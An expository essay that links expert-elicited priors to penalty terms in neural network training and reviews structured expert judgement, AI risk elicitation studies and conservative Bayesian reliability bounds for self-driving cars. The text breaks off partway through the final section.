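# Expert knowledge as priors for neural networks, and safety constraints stated as probabilities

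## Priors, penalties and neural networks

In expert elicitation, a statistician questions engineers, doctors, safety inspectors or other specialists by a fixed procedure and converts their answers into a probability distribution over an unknown quantity, such as the failure rate of a pump. Statisticians call this distribution a prior because it describes what the specialists believe before they see the data. When data arrive, Bayes' rule combines them with the prior.

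Engineers can use expert knowledge to discourage dangerous behaviour in a neural network by adding a penalty to the loss, the number that training minimises. The loss measures how badly the network's outputs match a set of examples, and the penalty grows as the network violates a rule. This method requires no expert interviews and no estimates of probability.

Whether priors elicited from experts would improve on penalties is partly a mathematical question. Almost any penalty corresponds to a prior, and a network trained with the penalty is the single most probable network under that prior, given the training data. The correspondence covers only that one network, so any safety benefit a prior adds must come from the rest of the distribution over networks and from how people arrive at the prior.

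### Bayes' rule and the Bayesian neural network

Take an inspector who thinks that one valve in ten of a certain make is faulty. The prior probability of a fault is 0.1. A pressure test triggers an alarm for 80% of faulty valves and 20% of good ones, and it has just done so for this valve. The two percentages are likelihoods: each is the probability of the observed data under one hypothesis. Prior times likelihood comes to 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for a faulty valve and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for a good one. Dividing by the sum, 0.26, turns these back into probabilities, and a fault now has probability 0.31. That is the posterior. For a hypothesis w and data D the rule is

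p(w | D) = p(D | w) × p(w) / p(D)

where p(D) adds up the products over all hypotheses and only serves to make the posterior probabilities sum to one.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input, such as the pixels of an image, passes through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. Training repeatedly changes all the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and produces a single setting of the weights.

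A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over weight settings instead. The prior p(w) covers all possible settings before training, and Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior p(w | D). To predict the output y for a new input x, one averages over the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

As Arbel, Pitas and colleagues explain in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), nobody can compute this integral exactly for a realistic network. Practitioners approximate it by sampling weight settings from the posterior or by replacing the posterior with a simpler distribution that resembles it.

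### Experts know outputs, priors sit on weights

An expert on braking can say that a car must brake harder as an obstacle gets closer, or that it must never accelerate towards a pedestrian. These statements are about the outputs of the network that drives the car, and experts have no such opinions about its individual weights. Matsubara, Oates and Briol (2021) describe two difficulties in *The Ridgelet Prior*. It is hard to understand how a single weight affects the output, and there may be several million weights, too many to consider one by one.

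Weight space contains all possible weight settings, and function space contains the input-output mappings that those settings produce. Beliefs about behaviour concern function space, but the prior of a Bayesian neural network is usually defined in weight space. Translating between the two is difficult because many weight settings produce the same function. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) show this with a very small network in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*. With one hidden unit and no nonlinearity, the network computes f(x) = w₁w₂x, so the settings (2, 3) and (6, 1) both give 6x. If each weight has an independent Gaussian prior, a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation 1, the prior density at (2, 3) is e¹², or about 160,000, times the density at (6, 1). An expert who was thinking about the function 6x would not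 expect to have expressed this preference.

Independent Gaussians of this kind are nevertheless the de facto standard, as Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) note in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, though they doubt that these priors match anyone's beliefs. In networks trained in the ordinary way, they found strong spatial correlations in the weights of image networks and heavy tails (more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce) in those of fully connected ones. Building these features into the prior improved results on several image datasets. Alberts and Bilionis (2025), in *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels*, say that the default is convenient but rarely constrains outputs in a meaningful way.

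In the thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, Miani (2026) also points out an internal oddity of Gaussian priors centred on zero. A prior should equal the average of the posteriors one expects to reach over all the datasets one might see. But a Gaussian centred on zero peaks at the network whose weights are all zero, which usually fits the data terribly, so hardly any dataset would lead to that network.

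For safety, the more worrying consequence is that a network's uncertainty may not grow on inputs far from its training data. Matsubara and colleagues show that this can happen under common weight priors, because outputs at distant inputs can remain strongly correlated.

*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) defends the default Gaussian prior, arguing that a simple prior on weights, combined with a well-designed architecture, induces a rich and sensible distribution over functions, including reasonable correlations between similar images. Kobialka and colleagues also recommend the Gaussian, after finding that in networks with more units than they need, the posterior over weights becomes more orderly and takes on the shape of the prior. Both defences may well be right about prediction in general, but a generic prior gives the braking expert no way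 to specify what the car must not do. Some researchers therefore try to state the prior over functions directly, which *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) justifies on the ground that such priors are easier to elicit. Others write forbidden outputs into the prior of a small network.

### From a prior to a penalty

Start from Bayes' rule and take the negative logarithm of both sides (all logarithms here are natural):

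−log p(w | D) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w) + log p(D)

If the n training examples are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is a product over examples, and its negative logarithm is a sum:

−log p(D | w) = Σ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) = L(w)

This is the ordinary training loss. For a classifier it is the cross-entropy, and for a network that predicts a number with Gaussian noise it is the squared error, up to constants. Next suppose that the prior has the form p(w) ∝ exp(−R(w)) for some function R. Then −log p(w) is R(w) plus a constant, and

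−log p(w | D) = L(w) + R(w) + constant

The right-hand side is a loss plus a penalty. The constant does not depend on w, so the weights that minimise the penalised loss also maximise the posterior. Statisticians call these weights the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

The standard example is weight decay, a penalty on large weights that engineers add to keep a network from fitting noise. A Gaussian prior with standard deviation τ has density proportional to exp(−‖w‖² / 2τ²), where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The matching penalty is therefore ‖w‖² / 2τ², which is weight decay with coefficient 1/(2τ²). *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of a network that is learning to recognise dogs and may pick up the false pattern that white things are dogs. Using the pattern lowers the loss only a little, because white dogs make up a small part of the data. The weights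 that carry the pattern can add more to the penalty than they reduce the loss, in which case the network that minimises the total does not include them.

A safety penalty fits the same formula. Suppose R(w) adds 5 for every test situation in which the network breaks a rule. As a prior, this makes a weight setting e⁵ (about 148) times less probable for each violation. A penalty that is zero for every compliant network may not define a proper distribution, because the set of compliant weight settings can be unbounded, but adding some weight decay fixes this. Fine-tuning a language model with a penalty for drifting from its starting point has a similar Bayesian interpretation.

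In this vocabulary, a soft constraint puts a finite penalty on violations, or equivalently gives them a small but positive prior probability. A hard constraint allows no violations, so their penalty is infinite and their prior probability is zero.

### A forbidden function with prior probability 0.01

An example with two functions shows what the correspondence covers. The permitted function keeps a safety rule, and the forbidden function breaks it on some inputs. An expert gives the forbidden function a prior probability of 0.01 of correctly describing the task. The training examples come from human operators who like to cut corners, so each example is 1.1 times as probable under the forbidden function as under the permitted one. The odds of the forbidden function therefore start at 1 to 99, and each example multiplies them by 1.1.

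| Examples seen | Posterior probability of the forbidden function | MAP estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | permitted |
| 24 | 0.09 | permitted |
| 40 | 0.31 | permitted |
| 48 | 0.495 | permitted |
| 49 | 0.52 | forbidden |
| 100 | 0.99 | forbidden |

The forbidden function overtakes after 49 examples. On a log scale, it starts log 99 (about 4.6) behind and gains log 1.1 (about 0.095) with each example, so it needs a little over 48 examples to catch up. Without a prior, adding a penalty of 4.6 to the forbidden function's summed log loss would produce the same switch at the same point.

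The engineer would not get the middle column. Suppose that on some input the permitted function stops a machine and the forbidden one lets it run. After 40 examples the penalised solution stops the machine, with no sign that anything is changing, but under the posterior average the probability of letting it run is already 0.31. If the plant's rule were to call a human whenever that probability exceeded 5%, the call would come after 18 examples, 31 examples before the penalised solution switches to letting the machine run. Arbel and colleagues do not call a MAP estimate Bayesian in itself, because it does not average over the posterior.

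Averaging gives a probability that someone can act on, but it does not make the machine safe. After 40 examples, a controller that drew a function at random from the posterior would pick the forbidden one nearly a third of the time, while the MAP controller would still behave well. For a real network, the probability also comes from an approximation to the posterior, so it may be inaccurate.

The example also shows that a soft constraint gives little protection if the data consistently favour the forbidden function. With a prior probability of one in ten thousand, the forbidden function becomes the more probable one after 97 examples, and with one in a million, after 145. Making the prior probability a hundred times smaller adds only about 48 examples. Training sets often contain millions, and Arbel and colleagues ask whether the details of a prior matter at all at that scale. For safety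 they can, because dangerous situations tend to be rare in the data. If the two functions differ only on inputs that never occur in training, every example is equally probable under both. The factor is then 1.0 instead of 1.1, so the forbidden function stays at 0.01 after any number of examples, and only the expert's judgement counts against it.

### Summed and averaged losses

The penalty of 4.6 applied to the loss summed over all examples. In practice engineers often minimise the average loss, L(w)/n, plus a penalty. Multiplying that whole expression by n does not move its minimum, and gives

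L(w) + n × R(w)

A fixed penalty R(w) on the averaged loss acts as a prior proportional to exp(−n × R(w)), which gets stronger with every example added to the dataset. In the two-function case, a penalty of 4.6 with 49 examples implies prior odds of 99⁴⁹ to 1 against the forbidden function, roughly a one followed by 98 zeros. The forbidden function lowers the averaged loss by only 0.095, so no amount of data can overcome that penalty. With a penalty of 0.05, the forbidden function would win from the first example on. The outcome depends on whether the penalty exceeds 0.095, regardless of the size of the dataset. To reproduce the expert's prior of 0.01, the penalty on the averaged loss would have to shrink as 4.6/n.

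Some engineers may prefer the version whose influence does not fade as the data grow, which is defensible for a rule that should hold however the operators behave. But that version penalizes violations rather than expressing an expert's prior belief about the task, since a belief fixed before the data came in would not strengthen in proportion to the number of examples.

### What a penalty weight means

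When an expert gives an event a probability of 0.01, others can ask what that number is based on. They can also collect a hundred such judgements and count how many of the events occurred. If about one did, the expert is well calibrated. A penalty weight of 0.01 cannot be checked in these ways until someone specifies the rest of the model.

Squared error shows why. Let the noise in the data have standard deviation σ and the weights a Gaussian prior with standard deviation τ. After multiplying through by 2σ², the penalised loss is

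Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + (σ²/τ²) ‖w‖²

The coefficient is a ratio, so a value of 0.01 could mean noise of 0.1 and weights of typical size 1, or noise of 1 and weights of typical size 10. These are quite different beliefs, but training treats them identically. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015) describes the same trade-off, in which one weight-decay value combines the prior's scale and the precision of the observations. Engineers also often choose the coefficient for reasons unrelated to belief. According to *On the Overlooked Pitfalls of Weight Decay and How to Mitigate Them* (2020), weight decay also affects how fast training converges and how stable the result is. A coefficient tuned for those purposes reflects the needs of the training run at least as much as anyone's beliefs about the task.

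When a penalty is written as a prior, simple arithmetic can show whether its strength is reasonable. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) compares two Gaussian priors for a simple star classifier whose weights are of order 1 to 4. The strong prior has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a weight of 1 is ten standard deviations from the mean. The weak prior has a standard deviation of about 32, so about 90% of weights drawn from it would exceed 4 in absolute value. Neither looks like a sensible belief about this classifier.

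For a large network, it is better to check the prior through the network's outputs. Running the network with weights drawn from the prior, before any training, gives a sample from the prior predictive distribution. If the braking expert allows late braking in 1% of cases but it happens in 30% of the draws, the prior is wrong, and anyone can see this without any data.

### The most probable weights depend on the coordinates

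With two functions, it is clear which is more probable. But weights vary continuously, so "most probable" means having the highest density, or probability per unit of length. Stretching the scale in one place lowers the density there.

A weight θ with a standard Gaussian prior has its highest density at θ = 0. If the same weight is described by its inverse, 1/θ, the change of variable multiplies the density by θ². The new density is proportional to θ² exp(−θ²/2), which peaks at θ = ±√2, or about ±1.4. The most probable value therefore depends on how the weight is described, even though both descriptions express the same beliefs and give a probability of 0.68 that θ lies between −1 and 1.

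In *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023) tried this inversion on a model that fits a curve as a sum of bumps. The MAP estimate had small weights and a smooth curve in the original coordinates, but inverting them removed the preference for small weights and made the curve rougher. They also showed that a suitable choice of coordinates can make any weight setting the MAP estimate, regardless of the data.

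How much this dependence on coordinates matters is disputed. *Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors* (2021) reports that critics reject the MAP estimate as a Bayesian quantity for this reason, and constructs a version that does not change with the parametrization. *Measuring Statistical Evidence* (2024) argues that the problem disappears in any given application once the parameters are divided into a meaningful finite set. Qiu and colleagues themselves question whether it is a serious defect in practice, since nobody changes coordinates during training and existing methods were developed around the standard ones. Searching for the most probable function instead removes the dependence, but they found that it can lead to absurd solutions with infinite density and can need far more computation.

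Their doubt seems reasonable for predictive accuracy, but a safety argument is more vulnerable to a change of coordinates. The claim that the most probable network obeys the rule can be true in one set of coordinates and false in another, whereas a posterior probability of violation of 0.31 is the same in all of them.

### Cromwell's rule

If the expert had given the forbidden function a prior probability of exactly zero, it would have stayed at zero after any number of examples, because zero times 1.1 is still zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley used the name Cromwell's rule for the advice to reserve probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that are logically false or true. The name comes from a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

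The expert may be mistaken. For example, a rule against running a vessel above a certain pressure may have been written for an older design, and operators may break it because the new vessels can withstand the pressure. A prior of 0.01 would let the operators' record correct the rule, but with a prior of zero, the posterior would show no trace of the disagreement, however long the record became.

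How a constraint should be encoded depends on whether the expert has stated a belief or an order. "Pressures above this level crack the seals" is a belief about the world, so Cromwell's rule applies. "Do not exceed this pressure" may be an order from someone with the authority to give it. Evidence that operators often exceed the limit is not evidence against the order, but it would count against a soft prior, and 49 examples of disobedience would be enough to overturn it. An order therefore needs a hard constraint, such as an output layer that cannot produce a value above the limit. Elicitation is a method for beliefs, but many safety rules are orders based on a belief that nobody has examined for years.

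For the beliefs, the exact probability matters a great deal. An expert who means "very unlikely" might write 0.01 or 0.0001. In the two-function case, the forbidden function becomes the more probable one after 49 examples with the first number and after 97 with the second. One can test whether experts can tell such probabilities apart by asking them about quantities whose true values are already on record.

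## Expert panels tested on questions with known answers

Statisticians call questions with known answers "calibration questions." Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, built a method of elicitation around them in the late 1980s, and analysts have since used it on nuclear safety, food poisoning, volcanoes and ice sheets. Because every panel answered some questions that the analysts could check, the studies also show that most of the specialists judged their own uncertainty badly.

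### Interviewing an engineer about a pump

Suppose a plant has bought a new type of pump with no operating record and needs a prior for its failure rate. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three roles in this work. The expert knows the subject, the facilitator interviews her, and the analyst turns her answers into a distribution. One person can be both facilitator and analyst. A panel usually has several experts, and the analyst looks for people with different employers and specialities so that they do not all make the same mistake.

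Most of the effort goes into wording the questions. Nobody can observe a failure rate, only failures, so Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, recommend a thought experiment: a measurement that someone could make in principle but not in practice. For the pump, the analyst might ask how many failures a thousand pumps would have on average if each ran for 1,000 hours, and would specify the liquid, the maintenance schedule and what counts as a failure. (Some methods ask only for predictions of data and leave the analyst to compute the prior on the rate.)

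The scale on which a question is asked also matters. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, warn against asking for the inverse of the quantity an expert normally uses, which here would mean asking for failures per hour when the engineer thinks in hours between failures. They also describe an expert who expects one of ten healthy coral reefs to become diseased. Her low estimate, the 5th percentile, has to be below one, so it must be zero. If the analyst treats the count as continuous, that estimate implies a 5% chance that a negative number of reefs will become diseased.

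Before the real questions, the expert answers practice questions, sometimes about the weather, to get used to expressing uncertainty in numbers. She then gives three percentiles for each quantity, usually the 5th, 50th and 95th. The 50th is her median, and she thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value exceeds the 95th. When the quantity is a very small percentage, experts often put the 5th percentile at exactly 0%, which causes trouble. If coaching does not help, Hanea and Nane say, analysts usually add a tiny number such as 10⁻⁸, although the expert never stated it.

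Our engineer's median is 10 failures per thousand pumps, and her 95th percentile is 50. These correspond to rates of 0.01 and 0.05 failures per 1,000 hours.

### Two curves through the same answers

The analyst now needs a full distribution. One common choice is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. The median puts the centre of the curve at ln 0.01. The 95th percentile, which is five times the median, lies 1.645 standard deviations above the centre, so the standard deviation is ln 5 / 1.645 = 0.978. A rate of 0.5, or one failure for every two pumps per 1,000 hours, is 50 times the median. It lies ln 50 / 0.978 = 4.0 standard deviations above the centre, so the probability of exceeding it is about 0.00003.

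Another choice is the log-logistic, which looks similar but has a heavier tail:

P(rate > x) = 1 / (1 + (x / 0.01)^β)

The median is right for any β. To put 5% of the probability above 0.05, the analyst needs 5^β = 19, so β = 1.83. The probability of a rate above 0.5 is then 1 / (1 + 50^1.83), or about 0.0008.

| Failures per 1,000 hours | Probability of a higher rate, lognormal | Probability of a higher rate, log-logistic |
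|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | 0.00003 | 0.0008 |
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0002 |

Both curves match everything the engineer said, but a dangerous pump is 24 times as probable under one as under the other. Asking for her 5th percentile would not help, since it is 0.002 on both. Their 75th percentiles are 0.019 and 0.018, a difference of about one failure per thousand pumps, which is too small for any engineer to judge. The probability of the dangerous outcome depends on which family of distributions the analyst picked.

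The difference persists when data arrive. Suppose that one of the pumps fails twice in its first 2,000 hours, and that failures occur independently at a constant rate. The posterior probability that the rate exceeds 0.5 is then about 0.006 under the lognormal prior and 0.11 under the log-logistic. If the plant shut the pumps down when this probability reached 5%, the analyst's choice of curve would determine whether they kept running.

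Hanea and Nane point out that any such family adds information the expert did not give and may not agree with. Cooke's method instead spreads the probability evenly between the percentiles. It also needs end points, so by default it takes the range from the panel's lowest 5th percentile to its highest 95th percentile and extends it by 10% at each end. If our engineer were the only expert and put her 5th percentile at 0.002, the range would end at about 0.055, and a rate of 0.5 would have zero probability, which breaks Cromwell's rule. If a colleague with a 95th percentile of 1 joined the panel, the range would widen, and the engineer's own distribution would give rates above 0.5 a probability of 0.029, even though she had not changed her mind.

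A careful analyst gives the expert feedback at this stage by explaining what the fitted curve implies. The rate with a one in a thousand chance of being exceeded is 0.21 under the lognormal and 0.44 under the log-logistic, so the engineer could say which seems closer to her own view. She would then be choosing the curve instead of the analyst, which is an improvement if she can judge chances of one in a thousand.

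### A shared distribution or a weighted average

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), developed by the statisticians Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan, combines several experts' judgements through discussion. The experts first write down their judgements privately. A facilitator then shows the answers to the group, the experts explain their reasons, and they agree on one distribution that an impartial observer might hold after hearing the discussion. The analyst fits a curve, shows the group its implications and revises it until they accept it. Mikkola and colleagues name SHELF as one of the few actively developed elicitation tools, whose users are still a tiny fraction of the people who build probabilistic models.

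Discussion lets experts share evidence and discover that they understood a question differently. Hanea and Nane list group biases and dominating personalities among its dangers.

In Cooke's method, which he called the Classical Model, the experts agree beforehand on a rule for combining their answers, but they do not have to agree on a distribution. The analyst then applies the rule, which is a weighted average of the experts' distributions, with weights that depend on how each expert did on the calibration questions.

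Experts' judgments should be combined by averaging their distributions rather than their percentiles. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a value lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging their percentiles gives a range from 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range and overlaps with neither. Averaging their distributions keeps both ranges as possibilities.

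Cooke and colleagues describe a panel on food poisoning in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but when the analysts combined the experts' full distributions and took the median of the result, it was close to 200, whether or not they weighted the experts by performance. A few very high guesses can greatly raise an average of medians, but they only add some probability at the top of a combined distribution.

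### How the Classical Model scores experts

The accuracy score measures whether the true values fall where the expert said they would. Her three percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals, and if she is well calibrated, 5% of true values will fall below her 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th, and 5% above. Call these shares p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05), and let s be the shares that actually occur over M calibration questions. The mismatch between them is

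I(s, p) = Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

which is zero when they are equal. For a well-calibrated expert, 2M × I(s, p) approximately follows a standard distribution, the chi-square with three degrees of freedom. The accuracy score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would show at least this much mismatch by bad luck:

accuracy = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2M × I(s, p))

With ten questions, the highest possible score is 0.83, which an expert gets when one true value falls below the range, one falls above it and four fall in each of the two middle intervals. An expert with three true values below the range, three above it and two in each middle interval scores 0.002.

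Small differences in this score mean little. Hanea and Nane construct two experts with identical 90% ranges on ten questions. One expert's medians exactly match the true values on four of the questions, but that expert scores 0.39 and the other scores 0.83, because an exact match counts as falling in the lower interval. Hanea and Nane advise treating any score above about 0.05 as acceptable.

An expert could be accurate and useless by always giving enormous ranges, so there is also an information score. This compares her distribution with a flat one over the range that covers the whole panel's answers. If rₖ is the fraction of that range taken up by her k-th interval, then for one question

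information = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

and the analyst averages over the questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert with percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one with percentiles of 5, 15 and 25 scores 1.2.

An expert's weight is proportional to accuracy times information, and is zero if accuracy is below a cutoff. The analyst usually chooses the cutoff that gives the combination the best score. Accuracy affects the weights more than information does, because it can vary by factors of thousands. If one expert has an accuracy of 0.5 and an information score of 1, and another has an accuracy of 0.002 and an information score of 2, the first gets 99% of the weight.

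### The record of 530 experts

Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies from after 2006, in which 530 experts assessed 580 calibration variables from their own fields. About three quarters of the experts had accuracy scores below 0.05. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of an earlier set of 322 experts also scored below 0.05.

The test is lenient, which makes this result worse than it may sound. With ten questions, an expert could have four true values outside her 90% ranges, two on each side, and still pass with a score of 0.10 if the other six were evenly split around her medians. Overly wide ranges alone would not make her fail either. If all ten true values fell inside her ranges, five on each side of her medians, she would score 0.55. Experts who fail have usually given ranges that are too narrow, or medians that are consistently too high or too low.

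Combining experts' judgments helps a great deal. Hanea and Nane looked at 222 combined distributions from 74 studies, some weighted equally and some by performance, and only 6.7% scored below 0.05. The performance-weighted ones had an advantage because analysts tested them on the same questions they had used to set the weights.

For a fairer comparison, Cooke and colleagues computed the weights from 80% of each study's calibration questions and tested the combination on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weighting had the higher product of accuracy and information in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of it scoring higher in at least 42 would be about one in five million.

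### Do the weights reward skill or luck?

Critics of performance weighting suspect that much of the difference between experts is noise. An expert may be tired, or the ten questions may happen to suit her. Cooke and colleagues, who attribute this concern to Wilson and to Winkler, tested it by shuffling the answers within each panel a thousand times, so that every imaginary expert had a random mixture of real experts' answers. If the differences were only noise, about 2.5 of the 49 real panels should have an average accuracy above the 95th percentile of their shuffled versions. In fact 20 did. Cooke and colleagues estimate that the noise explanation may hold for about a fifth of the panels.

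Expert skill is real, but a particular set of weights can depend heavily on which questions are used to calculate it. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues recomputed the weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from none to all of the total, depending on which questions were left out. They conclude that this kind of test supports the method in general but not any specific combination.

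Performance weighting's advantage in the 42 studies also depends on the scoring method. On the held-out questions, equal weighting was more accurate, with a mean score of 0.54 against 0.43, and performance weighting won because its distributions were narrower. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, had found the same pattern in 33 of the studies and called it an "out-of-sample penalty". Defenders of performance weighting can reply that a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5, so 0.43 is not a bad score, and that a narrower range is more useful. They can also point to single-number predictions, which neither score rewards directly. The equal average of the experts' medians had errors 1.65 times as large as those of performance-weighted distributions and 1.46 times as large as those of equally weighted ones. Most of that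 gain comes from combining distributions instead of averaging medians, and performance weights add about 13%.

For a safety prior, I would put more weight on the lost accuracy than a forecaster of beef samples would, because a range that is too narrow can leave out the accident. Suppose that 19 of 20 experts consider a failure rate above 0.5 practically impossible and the other gives it a 2% chance. An equally weighted average gives it 0.1%, but the Classical Model may give it zero probability if the dissenter's score falls below the cutoff. Hanea and Nane answer that experts with zero weight still help to set the range of possible values, and that others on the panel have usually contributed the same knowledge. Their answer is less reassuring when the dissenter knows about a fault that nobody else has seen. Analysts can easily compute both averages, and a large difference in the tail would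 be a good reason to ask the dissenter to explain their estimate.

### Calibration questions for a harm that has never happened

The best calibration questions concern the same subject as the question of interest, and their answers become known soon after the interviews. Hanea and Nane rank these above questions about existing but unpublished data, and rank questions about past data from a neighbouring subject last. They describe a panel on a parasite that had just appeared in a new species of oyster. The analysts had no data on the parasite in that species, so they asked about the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster.

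Several groups have now used expert elicitation for harms from AI, where comparable cases with known answers are harder to find. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends expert judgement for failures with no historical data, but warns that a recent, widely discussed failure can lead experts to overestimate a risk.

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with the help of a language model. The researchers told the experts that the probability without a model was 25%, and described each hypothetical model by the hardest task it could solve in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Seven experts answered every question, but the researchers excluded two who had misread the question.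 The estimates rose to 30–35% for the models of early 2025 and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

The experts worked in two separate groups. For one of the harder tasks, three experts in the first group began with 55%, 40% and 60%, and two in the second with 35% and 32%. After discussion, the first group stood at 60%, 55% and 60%, and the second at 33% and 33%. The estimates within each group had moved closer together, so either group alone would have looked close to consensus. The two groups disagreed about the evidence. The first thought that solving such tasks would help criminals who lack technical skill, while the second thought that isolated puzzles reveal little about the messy work of real malware. The study included no calibration questions, so there was no record of past performance to help choose between the groups.

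Later projects kept the structure and enlarged it. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. One model of ransomware attacks requires 50 such estimates from each expert. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the procedure: experts hold a discussion and then revise their individual estimates, without having to reach consensus.

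Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, argue that no one can observe the probability that an attacker succeeds, since any single outcome is compatible with many different probabilities. One can only check whether an estimator passes tests that any reliable estimator should pass, such as predicting similar quantities that are observable. They used language models with assigned professional personas as experts and had them estimate the success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. The two strongest models were off by about 5 to 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the mean of the other agents. The ranges they gave as plausible contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz caution that these were not confidence intervals, but anyone who used them as 90% ranges in a prior would be overconfident.

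A good result on this calibration test shows that the panel can predict benchmark scores. The test cannot settle the dispute between the two groups of human experts, because they disagreed about whether benchmark scores are good evidence about real attacks.

A 2022 tournament offers the most direct evidence on whether accuracy on checkable questions helps with uncheckable ones. In it, 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) made predictions about near-term events and about threats to humanity by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with known outcomes so far and their estimates of existential risk. Weighting the panel by short-term accuracy would therefore have barely changed its estimate of that risk. The accurate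 forecasters may still be right about the long run, but their accuracy does not favour either the optimists or the pessimists.

The same tournament revealed an error that weighting could not have fixed. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. A weighted average always lies between the highest and lowest estimates, so it is of little use when nearly everyone is wrong in the same direction. More recent forecasts may have the same problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median forecast of 60% that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that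 a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude announced a proof of one of them on 20 November 2026. One event cannot refute a forecast of 60%, but the announcement came 14 years before the deadline.

That panel surveys its members repeatedly, which makes better calibration questions possible. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* found that in May and June 2026, the median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026 to reach $25 billion if AI progress was slow and $31 billion if it was rapid. The actual figure will be known long before anyone can tell whether the catastrophes in the same survey will happen. The institute also plans to look at what its most accurate forecasters believe about other topics, which is close to the idea behind the Classical Model.

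A typical panel answers about a dozen calibration questions, and even a long series would be a weak test of very small probabilities. In the 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. To show that events an expert rates at 1% are in fact much less likely, an analyst would need about 300 independent events with that rating, none of which happened. A calibrated expert would have a slightly less than 5% chance of that result (0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049).

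Some of the reported uncertainty also comes from how the question is worded. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that a single probability hides how much of an expert's answer rests on ignorance. It proposes two numbers instead: belief, the probability that the evidence positively supports, and plausibility, the highest probability that the evidence allows. An engineer who cannot supply the whole curve for a new pump may still be able to defend one bound on it.

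## Bounding the failure rate of a self-driving car from partial beliefs

An engineer who can defend only one bound on a failure rate has not specified a prior, because infinitely many distributions satisfy that bound. In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the analyst considers every prior consistent with what the engineer said, finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion after the tests, and reports that conclusion. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, trace the idea to a 2011 paper by Bishop and colleagues. In the pump example, the analyst's choice of prior changed the probability of a dangerous rate 24-fold. CBI removes that choice, but it always assumes the least favourable prior.

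### The least favourable prior

Let X be the unknown probability that a car fails a randomly chosen test. A regulator requires X to be at most p = 0.0001. The engineers aimed for a stricter goal, ε = 0.00001, and before testing an assessor has confidence θ = 0.9 that they reached it. The assessor has no opinion about how the probability is spread on either side of ε.

The car then passes n tests. If the outcomes are independent, a car with failure probability x passes them all with probability (1 − x)ⁿ, which falls as x rises. By Bayes' rule, the posterior confidence that X is at most p is

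G / (G + B)

G is the sum of (1 − x)ⁿ over the acceptable values of x, with each term weighted by the prior probability of that value. B is the same sum over the unacceptable values. The least favourable prior makes G as small and B as large as the assessor's statement allows.

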